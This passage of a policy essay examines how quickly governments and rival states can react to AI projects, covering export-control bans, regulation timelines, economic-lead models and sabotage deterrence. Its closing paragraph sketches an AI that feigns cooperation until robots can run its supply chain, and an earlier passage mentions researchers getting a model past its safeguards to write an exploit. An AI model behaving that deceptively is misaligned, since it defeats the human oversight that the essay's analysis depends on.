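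Outsiders find it even harder to see what the chips are being used for. A data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are serving customers or running AI systems that do research. Anthropic gained a great deal of computing power by renting Colossus 1, without putting up a building. The best evidence that AI is taking over research at Anthropic came from the company itself.

Rival states also have spies, and Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects China to follow technical progress inside American AI projects because the projects' security is probably too weak to prevent it. But he says many influential people in China seem to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. They could have accurate information about an American project and still misjudge its importance until very late.

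### How quickly governments have acted

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released its AI model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, on 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

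The order took effect at once. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported late that night that both models were offline. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Because the company could not check users' nationality in real time, it cut off everyone.

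The government could move this fast because it did not need a new law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggests that it most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, although officials have published neither the order nor its legal basis. That act lets the Commerce Department send a company a private letter saying that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never used one to impose such a broad ban.

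Speed also increases the risk of a mistake. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing, and in one case it wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested several less capable models and found that they could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, the government withdrew a product with hundreds of millions of users over an ability that other companies' models already offered.

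Comprehensive regulation takes much longer. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Cooley. Its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The amendment became law six days before the original deadline. The new date is 40 months after the Act entered into force, which is longer than TSMC takes to construct a fab.

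The Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the postponement gives a standards committee time to publish technical standards showing companies how to comply. The extra time may produce better rules. The same amendment also bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, that ban took effect on 2 December 2026, little more than four months after the amendment became law. A narrow ban needs less preparation than a system of technical standards, so the timetable for the high-risk duties is a poor guide to how fast the EU could act in an emergency.

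The US Congress has also been slow. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November, three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require developers to report incidents and would let the government stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

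Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The sponsors' announcement does not mention a starting date. If Congress took a year to pass the bill and the 18 months ran from then, most of it would apply from about June 2029.

Officials are already acting without Congress. Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that the White House's new AI task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also say that a separate bill, which would require government approval before an advanced model is released, would largely put the administration's current practice into law. The United States can therefore act much faster than its legislative record suggests, but how fast it acts depends on a few officials and on what they choose to treat as a threat.

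### A fab, a data centre and a model

Suppose a government takes two months to notice a project. If it then takes one month to decide and can use an existing power that works immediately, it reacts in three months. If it instead needs a new law that takes 12 months to pass and another 18 to bring into force, it reacts in 32 months. The building times in the table come from projects described earlier.

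| Project | Time available | With an existing power (3 months) | With a new law (32 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fab for an existing process | 2–3 years to construct, 3–5 to reach full output | In time | Near the end of construction, before full output |
| Gigawatt data centre such as Colossus 2 | About 16 months | In time | Too late |
| Data centre in an empty factory, such as the first Colossus | 4 months | One month to spare | Too late |
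| Finished model on existing chips | Hours or days | Too late, unless the government knew about the model before its release | Too late |

Opponents who fail to stop a fab's construction can still block the delivery of its machines a year or two later. By contrast, the one-month margin for the first Colossus would disappear if the government took three months to notice the project instead of two.

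Missing the deadline matters less if opponents can undo the effect. A government can switch off a data centre after it opens, and it could withdraw Fable 5 after three days because Anthropic ran the model on servers it controlled. The government could not have recalled a model that users had already downloaded, or undone an attack carried out in those three days.

For software, the most useful time to react is before release. Training a leading model takes about three months, and the developer then tests it. Anthropic let the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and has since promised the US government earlier access to some new models. Governments and companies can lengthen this testing period, but it gives little protection against systems that a developer already uses internally during testing, or against a developer that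 refuses to cooperate.

### What a late start costs a rival

A rival that cannot stop a project may try to match it. Damon Binder, whose growth estimates appear earlier, gives the example of a country with a two-year lead in building an economy that doubles every year. By the time its rival starts, the leader's output has doubled twice and is four times the rival's. If both then grow at the same rate, that ratio stays the same.

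More generally, if two countries start out with the same output and the leader's then doubles every *T* years, a head start of *L* years makes its output 2ᴸᐟᵀ times the other country's.

| Head start | Output doubles every 4 years | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 1 year | 1.2 times | 2 times | 16 times |
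| 2 years | 1.4 times | 4 times | 256 times |

Binder expects the first doubling to take about four years, so a rival that responded during that period would lose relatively little. A rival that waited until growth was obviously explosive could fall much further behind. But the formula leaves out several possible advantages for a follower, which might start with more industry than the leader did or grow faster by copying methods that the leader had to invent. If the follower started with twice as much industry as the leader did, Binder's two-year lead would leave it with half the leader's output instead of a quarter.

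Nick Bostrom also compares a project's lead with the speed of change when he considers whether it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is an advantage large enough to dominate all rivals. If AI went from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks, a project a few months ahead would probably finish before any other had begun. If the transition took years or decades, several projects could go through it at the same time. By this reasoning, bottlenecks that slow the transition make domination less likely even if opponents just continue what they were already doing.

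A slow transition can still end in domination. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models how a temporary lead in AI could keep growing until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The model compares a leader and a follower by the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have.

In the simplest version, hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly. After the leader's initial head start ends, the gap in quality (*x*) and the gap in use (*z*) change as follows:

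d*x*/d*t* = *λ*ₓ*x* + *βz*

d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* + *λ*𝓏*z*

A negative *λ* means a gap tends to close as the follower copies the leader. *β* measures how much wider use improves the technology, and *ρ* measures how much better technology encourages wider use. If both *λ*s are negative, the lead fades when the product *λ*ₓ*λ*𝓏 is greater than *βρ* and grows when it is smaller.

In one of Sytsma's scenarios, both gaps close at 0.25 a year and the feedback is weak, with *β* at 0.05 and *ρ* at 0.1. The product of the *λ*s (0.0625) exceeds *βρ* (0.005), so the lead fades. In another, the gaps close at 0.2 a year, but *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9. *βρ* (0.81) then exceeds the product of the *λ*s (0.04), so the lead grows even without an intelligence explosion. If *λ*ₓ is positive, better AI directly widens the quality gap, and the lead always grows.

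The full model adds a hardware limit, which slows the leader when it wants to use more AI than its chips can run. But the leader's higher income lets it buy more hardware than the follower can afford, so the limit can later help protect its lead.

In Sytsma's model, slow building mostly postpones dominance. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing the model's values from wide ranges. The lead faded in about 20% of them. In 39–62%, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years. With a six-month head start, slower investment reduced the share that reached this gap from 53% to 45%, but raised the share in which the lead faded only from 20% to 22%.

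These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Sytsma drew *λ*ₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.5, so a lead in quality was set to reinforce itself in about five-eighths of the simulations. Those simulations produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps. The model also assumes that AI can do all human work, and it leaves out alliances and changes in institutions.

Sytsma tested what would happen if the follower intervened once the leader was five times richer. The strongest policy restricted the leader's chips, its investment in hardware and its ability to learn from wider use. It prevented a 100-fold gap within 20 years in 93% of the simulations without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. Intervening earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. The 93% comes from only about 80 simulations, but the pattern makes sense, because a policy that slows investment works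 best when investment is what keeps the lead growing.

### Who controls the slow steps

Bottlenecks can also help opponents by giving more of them a veto. Forethought expects a software intelligence explosion to concentrate power most, because it needs only chips and algorithms that someone already owns. It would probably begin in the United States, and a single company could end up far ahead of everyone else. An explosion that also relied on better chip technology would need companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. One that required many more fabs would need miners, builders and energy producers in many countries.

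Suppliers that are too weak to compete can still withhold cooperation, and Huawei's continuing shortage of chips shows how damaging that can be. But a supplier has this power only until the builder can replace the supplier, and some suppliers won't want to refuse a very profitable customer.

This wider distribution of power might not favour the opponents people have in mind. Forethought argues that a race to build factories would help countries with strong industry and permissive rules, which may favour authoritarian governments over democracies. A bottleneck that restrained an American company could therefore give China more influence over AI, and there is no guarantee that either would use AI safely.

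### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival state may prefer to attack an AI project rather than compete with it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of such attacks already restrains the major powers. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. In their view, if one state made an aggressive bid for control through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, using anything from cyberattacks on training runs to strikes on data centres.

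The proposal depends on physical infrastructure because rivals can watch and attack large data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these sites more transparent, build them far from cities and agree in advance how a conflict would escalate. These measures should make an attack less likely to start a wider war.

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a rough probability:

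- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (60%).
- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Multiplying the probabilities of these claims gives about 25%. Delaney treats the claims as largely independent, but he points out that China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation, so this figure is only a rough guide.

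Supporters of sabotage argue that China couldn't trust an American promise not to overthrow its government, because nobody could enforce that promise once the United States had overwhelming power. Opponents mainly fear escalation. Neither side knows exactly when an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack, and the United States could expand in small steps that never quite provoke a response. Supporters reply that uncertainty can also deter, and that China could start with small cyberattacks to show what it won't tolerate.

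A few strikes might also achieve less than the theory requires. Delaney notes that AI computing is very centralised and relatively easy to damage, but the largest site held only about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. Attackers would probably have to hit many sites to delay a whole country by six months. They could do more damage to the project they feared if it depended on one or two sites.

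Visible construction can also be dangerous, because a state that watches a rival build for three years may decide to attack before the project is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. A long delay therefore gives states time to negotiate or to start a preventive war, and fear can lead them to do either.

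### Harms that need no new hardware

Delays in building fabs give no protection against attacks that run on existing chips. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. Organisations in Japan reported 830 breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com. Many of these breaches probably involved AI.

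The British agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. Defenders already had this remedy but ran out of time, because thousands of organisations each had to install updates and change their habits, and an attacker only had to find one that hadn't.

Large-scale military dominance, by contrast, still seems to require physical production. Delaney argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. A country can keep its nuclear command systems off the internet, and an attempt to disable its missiles by other means might still leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. Several of the possible superweapons that Hendrycks and colleagues list, such as a missile shield or new kinds of drones, would have to be manufactured. A cyberweapon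 could destroy a country's critical infrastructure without needing a factory, but it might leave the country's nuclear weapons intact.

Economic dominance would also take time. Even in Sytsma's simulations with an intelligence explosion, the leader needed about ten years on average to become 100 times richer. But a far smaller advantage could be enough to coerce a weaker country. In the meantime, the leader could use better software to attack its rivals' data centres, which would lengthen their delays as well as shorten its own. It could also stockpile whatever its opponents planned to cut off, as Chinese companies did with HBM before the 2024 controls.

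People resisting a harmful AI system face a similar problem. Until robots could run its power stations and fabs, the system would depend on human workers, who could shut it down. An AI that understood this would have good reason to appear cooperative until the robots were ready. The years of construction would then help people only if they detected its intentions early or had already decided to limit how much of the supply chain it could run without them.
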